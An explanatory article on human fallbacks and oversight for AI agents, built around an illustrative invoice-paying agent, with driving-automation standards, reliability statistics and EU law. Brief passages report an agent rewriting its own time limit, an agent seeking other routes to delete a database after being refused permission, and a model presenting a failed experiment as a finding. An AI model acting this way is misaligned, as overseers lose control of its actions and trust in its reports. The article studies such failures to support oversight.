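# Human fallbacks for automated AI systems and the difficulty of debugging opaque models

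## What a fallback is, and how AI failures differ from software bugs

A fallback is what takes over when an automated system cannot or should not continue. It may be a person, a simpler program, an earlier version of the same program, or a safe stop. Airliners have pilots who fly when the autopilot disconnects, and companies that hand office work to AI similarly keep staff who can decide a case, correct it or take the work back. Such a person is a human backstop. The handover is the moment when responsibility for a case passes from the system to the fallback.

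A hypothetical company pays 10,000 invoices a day with an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. This one opens each invoice, finds the matching order in the company's records, checks the amount and the supplier's bank account, and sends the money. A few clerks who used to do the job by hand still work in the accounts department. What should happen when the agent can't handle an invoice, or handles one wrongly?

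### The parts of a fallback

A working fallback needs a trigger that detects trouble, someone or something to take over, a safe state in which the case can wait, and a way to resume normal work. In the example company, the trigger might be a missing order number. A clerk takes over, the invoice waits unpaid in a queue, and work resumes when the clerk releases the payment.

Makers of automated cars have had to define fallbacks more carefully than most, because a car travelling at 110 km/h still needs to be controlled when its automation stops working. The usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, usually called J3016. It defines a fallback as the response to either a failure that stops the system from driving reliably or the car leaving the conditions it was designed for,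 such as motorways in fair weather. A person may respond by driving or by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which the standard describes as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. If the automated system performs the fallback, it has to bring the car to that stopped condition.

The level of automation determines who has to respond. At Level 3, the car drives itself within its limits, but a person must be ready to take over. After alerting that person, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without human help. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car that has a failure in a city centre, turns on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and calls for emergency assistance.

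Under the standard, driving and performing the fallback are distinct functions, and the ability to do one doesn't imply the ability to do the other. A Level 3 car may handle a traffic jam well and still be unable to perform the fallback. This distinction matters well beyond cars. An agent that pays 9,990 of 10,000 invoices correctly has not shown that it can deal with the other ten, or even set them aside.

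In FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, the fallback follows a breach of the car's operating limits or a relevant system failure. A sensor, a piece of software or a person must first detect the failure. In products built on AI models, designers often use the model's own confidence to do this. Microsoft advises designers to find the threshold at which failure becomes more likely or its consequences worse, and to pass the task at that point to an older technology, a simpler version of the model or a person. Common problems it lists include a fallback that comes too late to help, and a person who misses the signal or doesn't know how to take over or what to do next.

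"Safe" is also a relative term. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is in less danger than one stopped in the fast lane. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a car can attain, given the limits of its driving system, from the condition one should expect of it, given only the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a car's software can only brake in its lane, then stopping there beside an empty shoulder is the best it can do. On this reading, that is all J3016 requires, even though a sound system would have pulled onto the shoulder. An industry group, AVSC (2025), has since published a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles. For the illustrative company, leaving an invoice unpaid is safe at first because no money moves, but after two months it leads to a late fee and an angry supplier.

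Resuming after a stop also takes some thought. A standard for stopping manoeuvres from ISO (2024), the international standards body, covers the full sequence from automated driving through the manoeuvre and standstill to manual driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a delivery vehicle parks itself at the side of a campus road after a failure, and a remote driver then steers it back to its yard. If the invoice agent stops halfway through a batch, someone must work out which payments have already left the bank before anyone restarts it, or some suppliers will be paid twice. Undoing a system's actions, or returning to an earlier version of the system, is called a rollback. It is much easier to undo a draft payment than one the supplier has already spent.

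### Approving, watching and being on call

People use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement that involves a person. In the strict sense, a human in the loop must act before the system's decision takes effect. In the invoice example, a clerk approves every payment, so no money moves while the clerk is away. A clerk who only watches can interrupt the agent, but payments continue unwatched when that clerk is away. A clerk on call does other work until the agent sends over a case. When this clerk is away, flagged invoices wait, but invoices the agent got wrong without flagging are paid, just as they would be if the clerk were there.

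J3016 distinguishes between supervising a system and being on call for it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, has to supervise by watching both the road and the system and braking if the system fails to. A Level 3 user only has to be receptive, meaning able to turn their attention to an alert. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can hear without having monitored it. The person on call can also be far from the car, like the remote staff who advise stuck Waymo robotaxis.

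A person's job title or place in the process doesn't determine how much power they have. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model from the theory of computation, a machine that can query an outside source, with a human as the source. It examines whether the human's answers can change the result. In trivial monitoring, the human can only stop the machine. In an endpoint action, the machine works up to a single real question, and the human's answer is the output. In an involved interaction, the human and machine go back and forth, with no limit fixed in advance. The paper's example is a route planner, which may present one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver from the early choices of where and when to travel.

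A clerk only has to recognise that something is wrong to stop a payment, but correcting it takes more skill. Chiodo and colleagues observe that when an arrangement requires a person to correct the machine, that person must be as capable as the machine at the original task. A company may therefore have plenty of clerks who can stop a payment and very few who can correct one. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

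### A bug in the code and an error in the model

The model is only one part of an agent. Zhu and Cai write the full system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, the ordinary software around it that supplies instructions, tools and permissions and handles retries. E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that gives it authority. When the invoice agent makes a bad payment, the fault may lie in the model, the harness, an outdated supplier record, or what the company told the agent to do.

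Suppose the fault is in the code that catches duplicate invoices. It compares invoice numbers as text, so it treats 00417 and 417 as different invoices and the company pays one bill twice. A programmer can run the same two documents through again, follow the program line by line, and find the faulty comparison. The programmer then adds a line that strips the leading zeros, and adds the pair of invoices to the company's tests to catch the mistake if a later change brings it back.

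Now suppose the model classifies a credit note as an invoice. A credit note records money that the supplier owes the company, so the company should not pay it. No programmer wrote a rule about credit notes. The model converts the document into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, through many layers of arithmetic to produce a result that means "invoice, pay it". The weights were set by training, an automatic process that adjusts them a little at a time to bring the model's output closer to the desired one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the outcome as a dense web of connections "that no human can easily decipher". An engineer with access to the model could print out every weight and multiplication behind the bad payment, but no single one would be the mistake in the way that the faulty comparison was.

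Kane (2025), in *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, sets out this contrast for readers outside the field. Kane argues that most bad behaviour in a model comes from the combined effect of large parts of its training data, so there is rarely one bad document to remove. Nobody has read all of the data either. FineWeb, one popular dataset, holds about 11.25 trillion words, which would take one person more than 85,000 years to read. Developers also can't be as sure of a repair as they can in ordinary software, because after retraining a model they know only that the odd behaviour has gone for the inputs they tested.

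Kane admits that this contrast is slightly oversimplified. Programs that run in parallel or across many computers produce bugs that are much harder to trace than a missing zero. Some errors that look like the model's also have an ordinary cause. If the harness had cut off the page with the words "credit note" on it, the company would have made the same wrong payment, and a programmer might have fixed the bug in an afternoon. Nobody could tell from the bank statement alone whether the model or the harness had caused the error.

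### What "opaque" means

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot understand how it gets from one to the other. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). The first is secrecy, when a firm or a state keeps a system's workings to itself. The second is a lack of technical training, since people who never learned to read code cannot understand it. The third is complexity, when a system's scale and way of working make it impossible for people to follow even if nothing is hidden.

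The illustrative company could face all of these kinds of opacity at once. If it rents its model from a supplier that keeps the weights secret, switching to a model with published weights would help. Its clerks can't read the payment code, but it can hire someone who can. Neither step would reduce the model's complexity, which is the kind of opacity that makes an AI failure different from a software bug. Even with the weights on its own computers and many experts on staff, the company would struggle to explain why the model misread that credit note, and very often the people who built the model would too.

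Researchers are still working out how opaque AI models are. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes research on the insides of models, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The latest work qualifies this somewhat. Much of the older pessimism rested on the observation that a single neuron, one of the small computing units in a network, seems to do many unrelated jobs. Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire disputed this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases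 they sampled.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't make a model as easy to debug as a program. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons. So even if the parts of a model may be readable, an error can still have no single location. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its old aim of fully explaining how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a turn towards nearer-term safety work, including tracing the root causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

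### Failures without an alarm, and failures that come together

A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, unlike a single error such as paying one credit note. An example is paying every credit note on which the supplier prints the label in small type at the foot of the page, which may continue for months.

Whether a failure triggers the fallback depends largely on how noticeable it is. If the agent crashes on a damaged file and an alert appears on a clerk's screen, the failure is loud, and the fallback can start. A silent failure is a wrong result that looks normal and raises no alarm. For example, the agent might pay the right amount to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. The payment goes through, the books balance, and the company learns of the error when the unpaid supplier calls.

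Software developers have run into this problem with code written by AI agents. Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, relays the account of a senior engineer whose product crashed twice because of features he had generated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The code had looked reasonable but contained bugs that were hard to spot. One engineer's account can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show how a bug can go unnoticed when a person reviews the code and crash the product later.

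Silent failures are especially hard for a human fallback to handle. Under J3016, the Level 3 user must respond to alerts from the system and to evident failures in the car itself, such as a burst tyre that pulls it to one side. If a dangerous fault produces neither an alert nor a pull on the steering wheel, the user won't know to take over. Likewise, the invoice clerk, however skilled, can't step in when nothing triggers the fallback.

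A fallback can also fail from the same cause as the system it backs up. Two failures are independent when one does not make the other more likely. In a common-cause failure, one event makes many systems, or a system and its fallback, fail together. SAE International gives the example of a car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup supply to reach a safe stop. This works as long as whatever disabled the main supply did not also disable the backup. J3016 also describes a last resort for when the driving system is completely disabled, in which a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. But SAE International acknowledges that in practice the driving system and the rest of the vehicle may share hardware and software, so this function may not be fully independent of the driving system.

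A little arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Suppose the illustrative agent gets one invoice in a thousand wrong, which makes ten a day. The company adds a second program to check each payment, and in tests on mistakes that clerks had made, this checker missed one in a hundred. The chance that an error gets past both is

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(checker fails | agent fails),

where the upright bar means "given that". If the checker does as well on the agent's mistakes as it did on the clerks', a wrong payment slips through about once every ten days. But if the checker runs on the same model and misreads the same documents, its test result is close to worthless. The last term could approach 1, and the company would be back to nearly ten wrong payments a day, each now with a checker's approval attached. Zhu and Cai count correlated failure among the costs of systems that combine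 several agents. People aren't exempt from it either: if a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details in the database, the agent and the clerk who looks up the same record will both send the money to the fraudster.

Whether a person can step in successfully when a system like the invoice agent fails therefore depends on several practical questions. Does the model's confidence fall when it is about to be wrong, so that a trigger can fire? Can a clerk who hasn't paid an invoice by hand for a year still judge a hard one? Are there enough clerks when thousands arrive at once? Once the immediate damage is under control, can anyone find out why the model erred, and change that without breaking something that used to work? And what does it cost a company to keep running a system that none of its staff fully understands? Engineers who expect people to remain the backstop and those who prefer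 built-in limits, automated checks or simpler models disagree mostly because they answer these questions differently.

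## Why many engineers expect people to remain the backstop

One reason to keep people behind an automated system is that engineers can't list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, or run enough tests to show that the failures they missed are rare. Conditions also change after the system is deployed, and some of its errors can't be undone. A person can draw on knowledge that the system lacks, and can be held accountable for what happens. Passi and Singh use similar reasoning in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, to conclude that human oversight of agents "will always be necessary".

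The claim that people will always be needed as the backstop is a strong one. Failures nobody listed, limited testing, changing conditions and errors that can't be undone all mean that something has to catch mistakes, but a spending limit or a second program could do that. Only the argument about a person's knowledge and responsibility explains why the backstop should be human.

### Failures that nobody can list

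Engineers who design a lift usually start their safety work by listing what can break, what would happen then, and what safeguard would limit the harm. This works because a lift does very few things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it can't work for agents, because developers make agents flexible on purpose. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take, let alone every way those could go wrong. If the illustrative invoice agent had ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, it would have 10²⁰ possible sequences. Most would be harmless or absurd, but nobody could check them all to find the harmful ones.

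Passi and Singh trace the failures to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. The user states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and tools carry the plan out. The user's meaning can be lost at either step, because the user has handed over judgement about how to do the job as well as the job itself. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Its developers had set the limit because they foresaw slow experiments, but a system rewriting its own limit is the kind of failure that people add to the list only after it happens.

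Better models don't necessarily make the list easier to write, because their remaining weaknesses may be harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, tried Anthropic's newest model before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged it close to expert level on much computer work. He found its gaps harder to describe because they no longer come down to simple errors or made-up facts, though this is one user's impression.

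A company can still contain a failure it didn't foresee. A cap of €5,000 on each payment limits the loss whatever the cause, which is why some engineers prefer built-in limits to human approval. Unforeseen failures are a bigger problem for a fallback that activates only when it detects a failure somebody anticipated.

### How many clean trials it takes

Even if nobody can list the ways an agent might fail, a company may be able to estimate how often it fails by running it on many cases. If nothing goes wrong, the company could conclude that failures are rare, and the more cases it ran, the lower the failure rate it could infer.

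Suppose the agent fails on a share p of cases, and the testers draw n cases independently from the work it will really do. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen none want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would have given such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value at which

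(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a thousand clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a thousand. Showing at the same confidence level that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need about 470,000 trials in total with no second failure.

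The illustrative company handles 300,000 invoices in thirty days, but a trial counts as clean only once someone has confirmed that the payment was right. At two minutes an invoice, checking them all would take 10,000 hours, or five to six years' work for one clerk. Even then, the checks would show only that the agent makes a wrong payment no more than about once every ten days. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing an agent over many steps costs far more than testing single answers, and that most companies that use agents can't afford reliable coverage.

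Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this point about safety-critical software in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aviation's target for the most catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also doubted that the problem could be avoided by having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions outvote a faulty one. This multiplies reliability only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can show by testing that they do at such low failure rates, which is also true of the invoice agent and its automated checker.

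Testers also have to recognise failures, and they can miss some if they check only final answers. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on ordinary lab tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed was close to the average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. It was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the researchers found out only because they reviewed how the agent had worked.

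The rule of three applies to people too. Hardly any company has checked its clerks' work on 300,000 invoices, and the clerks would very likely make more than three mistakes in that many. So the rule is a good reason to distrust claims that an agent is almost perfect, but it doesn't show that a person would do better. A defender of the human backstop can answer that companies have much more experience with the kinds of mistakes clerks make than with the kinds agents make.

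### After the test

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the conditions of use, but those conditions change. A supplier might redesign its invoices, or the illustrative company might buy a firm in Poland and start receiving bills in Polish. Fraudsters are a worse problem because they choose what to send. A forger who finds a layout that the agent misreads will use it again, so the failure rate on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to the failure rate on forged ones.

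The model also changes. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* on how well AI could do the work of their employer, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best performers were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November, when Hong published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, both companies had newer versions. A company that began a thirty-day trial of the best model in October might have finished it after a newer version came out. It could keep the version it tested and forgo the improvements. If it upgraded, the count of clean trials would, strictly speaking, go back to zero, since the new version might behave differently on inputs that the old one handled well.

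### Permanent errors, and what a person adds

A failure rate counts all failures equally, though some are much easier to fix. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Although a company can withdraw a manuscript, it usually can't recover money from a fraudster who has already moved it on, and it can't make leaked customer records private again. Mitchell and colleagues list deleting files, making unauthorised payments and publishing private data among the things agents may do.

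Errors like these call for a human in the loop in the strict sense. A person has to check at least the irreversible step before it happens, because a later review would come too late. The Rundown AI describes this division of labour at Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

A program could guard that step too, but one reason to use a person is that people know things the system was never told. The invoice clerk may have heard that a supplier's warehouse burned down last week, and so know that the delivery on the invoice can't have happened. In the fruit fly laboratory, an agent had to label each moment of a leg's movement as planted or swinging. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition.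 He also knew that Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. An agent that passes data between the two can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run without errors and produce a plausible plot.

The researchers could write such facts into the agent's instructions, and they argued about how many to include. The agent had to guess at the method when the instructions were sparse, but writing full instructions meant the scientists did much of the thinking themselves. They also had to know beforehand which facts would matter, which is the same problem as failures that can't be listed in advance.

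The other reason is that people can be held responsible. A supplier, an auditor or a court can demand an explanation from a manager and impose a penalty, and neither makes sense for a model. But Passi and Singh warn against keeping a person in the process mainly for this purpose. They use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. A clerk who must approve 2,000 payments a day, with no time to open the invoices, would be in that position. Responsibility is a good reason to keep a person only if that person has the time and authority to refuse.

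### Oversight by design

Both groups of researchers think oversight is necessary, but they mostly argue that present arrangements don't provide it. Passi worked on both studies, so their conclusions aren't fully independent. Passi and Singh say that effective oversight requires a person to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. In the products they studied, builders had mostly concentrated on intervention, which is little help to someone who can't tell when to intervene. They did so because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

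More information doesn't solve this by itself. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which five specialised agents work together. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing that one answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log, about the length of a research paper. Passi and Singh would rather have builders show a few cues that reveal trouble early, as the plot of the fly's legs does.

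Mitchell and colleagues list many measures for developers and for organisations that use agents. The reviewer can record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, to avoid being swayed by it. The agent can present related actions as one batch, and stop for explicit approval before a consequential step. An employer can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The illustrative company might plant a weekly invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. If the clerk approves it, the company should respond with a break or retraining, because long spells of watching wear down attention and skill. The reviewer also shouldn't be someone who gains from a quick approval.

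Developers often treat a user's approval of an AI system's plan as a sign of success and train the next version of the system on it. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, this training may reward smooth writing more than sound planning.

Most of these measures come from research on earlier kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the whole set on agents. Passi and Singh's laboratory is also a more favourable setting than an accounts department at the end of the month, since its scientists were there to examine how agents work. The two studies make a convincing case that including a person in the process is not enough, but they offer much less evidence that the full list of remedies would work or that companies would pay for it.

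### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law reflects a similar view for some uses of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The article also calls for them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong.

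It does not require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, a person who monitors the system and can intervene may be enough.

The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Paying suppliers isn't one of them, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the illustrative invoice agent. It would probably apply to a system that the same company used to screen job applicants.

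No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect.

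The delay did not change the substance of the oversight duties. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gave itself more time. Mitchell and colleagues object instead that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people realistically can do it.

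### How much work still needs a person

Recent measurements strongly suggest that people are still needed for demanding office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

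In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Nothing crashed, and a reader who didn't know how to set up such an experiment might have believed the finding.

In November, none of the six models Hong tested met the employee standard either, including the two that top Epoch's own index of benchmark results. A company that chose its model by benchmark scores would still have needed staff to correct the work.

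Epoch's average leaves out some of the progress, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks as models master them, the score on the remaining tasks understates how much work has been automated.

OpenAI has published two reports on its own researchers under the title *Research acceleration* (2026). In September it reported that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In November it estimated that its agents had finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks had changed, so some of the gain may come from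 researchers learning what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models.

Researchers chose to hand these tasks to agents, at a company with unusually skilled users and strong reasons to make agents work. An agent that fails on about half of them clearly needs a human backstop. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so it is risky to conclude from today's failures that people will always be needed.

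### Fewer cases, or none

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at making AI systems do what people intend (alignment). They answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Both points are true today, but the objection is about the future. Their stronger argument is that users want conflicting things, so no agent can be perfect for everyone. Paying a supplier early pleases the supplier but annoys the company's treasurer, and greater accuracy won't settle whose preference should come first. A person has to decide that, although one written policy might cover thousands of invoices.

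Passi and Singh reply that better agents will fail less often but will never stop failing. That is very likely right, but it doesn't show that people will always be needed as the backstop. People fail too, and a company has reason to keep a clerk only if the clerk prevents enough harm to justify the cost. Lifts once had attendants. Now nearly every journey runs without one, but people remain as a fallback. A lift that develops a fault stops by itself, and a trapped passenger presses a button to reach someone who can send help.

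Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that fewer cases will need a person with the claim that none will. There is already good evidence for the first claim, at least for some tasks. It includes Epoch's charts and a report from OpenAI that one team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments after attendance at such sessions fell. To establish the first claim for a whole job, a company would have to count all the cases, including those that staff never gave to the agent. It would also have to check a random sample of the cases that the agent completed without flagging, because it would otherwise count unnoticed failures as successes. If the share of cases that need a person falls and the error rate in the sample doesn't rise, the claim is true for that job.

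Showing that no case needs a person is much harder. OpenAI's agents left 77% of two-to-four-hour tasks unfinished in March and 54% in October. If that share kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, it would take about 18 years to reach one in 100,000. This gives a rough idea of how far an agent that usually succeeds is from one that needs no human backup. It isn't a forecast, because progress may speed up and many jobs are easier than AI research. The company would also need another fallback for permanent errors, and somebody would still have to answer for the results.

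The illustrative company could test directly whether a clerk makes a difference by sending a random half of its invoices to a clerk for approval, paying the other half without approval, and auditing both. If the agent errs on one in 1,000 invoices and the clerk would catch half of those errors, the company needs about 47,000 invoices in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. The experiment would take less than ten days. If the agent errs on only one in 100,000 and the clerk still catches half, the company needs 4.7 million invoices in each half, which would take more than two and a half years. The test therefore takes longer as the agent improves, and the company would probably have changed models several times before it had a result.

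## The case for relying on built-in limits, automated checks or simpler models

A company that doesn't trust a clerk to catch bad payments can set its payment system to refuse anything above a fixed amount. It can also have a second model review what the first one proposes, or replace the opaque model with one that a person can understand. Engineers who favour these options disagree about which is best, but they agree that human intervention is too unreliable for a system's safety to depend on it.

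### Doubts about the human backstop

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that people are too inconsistent to be relied on to approve an agent's actions over and over. They start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compared this to a hospital, where a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually someone misses a real emergency.

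Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a similar argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). These policies rely on officials to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that officials mostly can't. Green thinks the policies can also do harm, because an agency can point to the official who signs off and keep using a faulty algorithm. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

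Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, draw on Green's survey to count more than forty US government policies that require some human involvement. They think many lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have drawn up since 1951. Machines are better at repetitive work and people at improvising, so a lawmaker adds a person to the machine and expects to get the strengths of both. But the combination is a new system that can fail in new ways. The person may slow the machine down without improving its decisions, or the machine may work too fast for the person to think.

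In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain unknowingly transferred steering control from one station to another. A display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

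Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might have, and they don't argue for removing people. Some of the roles have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving a job. Unless a rule specifies the role, nobody can tell whether the person is fulfilling it.

Michigan's use of MIDAS, a program for finding benefit fraud, shows problems with both automation and human review. MIDAS accused people of fraud and, if they didn't reply to a questionnaire, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewers seem to have prevented many false accusations, although nobody had assigned cases to them at random, so they may have had easier ones. Even so, a process is not safe when nearly half its accusations are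 wrong. Michigan settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every fraud decision, but it also needed a more accurate program.

### Limits outside the agent

Brandwine instead proposes making someone responsible for an agent throughout its work, without asking that person to approve each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on behalf of Eric, not that Eric acted. If the agent writes a script that causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible.

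This partly answers the argument that a person must stay in the loop so that someone is accountable. It could still be unfair to the owner, who may have been asleep when the agent acted. But the owner can decide beforehand what the agent may do, which is more control than a clerk has when approving 2,000 payments a day. The arrangement is reasonable as long as the owner can narrow the agent's permissions or refuse to deploy it.

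Amazon sets those permissions in layers. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and a narrower policy applies to each task. Brandwine concedes that none of this is foolproof.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, explains why the limits should sit outside the agent. Companies want agents because they are flexible, he writes, and any attempt to restrict an agent's reasoning works against that, while a limit on its actions doesn't have to. In Brooker's design, the agent can reach the outside world only through a gateway, an ordinary program that allows or refuses each request to use a tool. If the gateway allows only one refund per order, up to the purchase price, anyone can work out the most the agent could refund, even if someone has tricked it with a malicious document.

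An instruction in the agent's prompt gives no such guarantee. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues write in *Assured Autonomy* (2026) that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". Brandwine describes an agent that was supposed to upgrade a database but kept trying to delete and recreate it. Telling the agent that it lacked permission didn't help, because it looked for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that deletion would disrupt a working service worked much better. Such explanations make bad attempts rarer, but a company that must not lose the database still needs a control that protects the data whatever command the agent tries.

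The company might start by giving the illustrative invoice agent narrow permissions. The agent can read invoices and orders and propose payments, but it can't edit suppliers' bank details. A €5,000 cap on each payment limits any single loss, but 10,000 payments a day at the cap would still total €50 million. So the company also limits total payments to €20,000 a day across all bank accounts it first paid less than 60 days ago. A fraudster who invents suppliers can then take at most €20,000 a day for the first two months, whatever method they use, which gives the company some time to notice.

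The company can also make payments easier to reverse by having the gateway hold each one until the next morning. A clerk who learns of a mistake before then can cancel the payment instead of trying to recover the money. Finally, the company can automatically halt payments to a supplier whose weekly total reaches three times its usual level.

These limits would prevent a disaster but not everyday errors. If the agent makes ten wrong €400 payments a day, they will pass every check and cost about €1 million over 250 working days, unless the company recovers some of the money. The limits also hold up legitimate payments. If 3% of invoices are for more than €5,000, clerks have to deal with 300 a day, which is ten hours' work at two minutes each. Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox, which isolates an agent from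 the systems it could damage, is safe but needs a lot of maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration.

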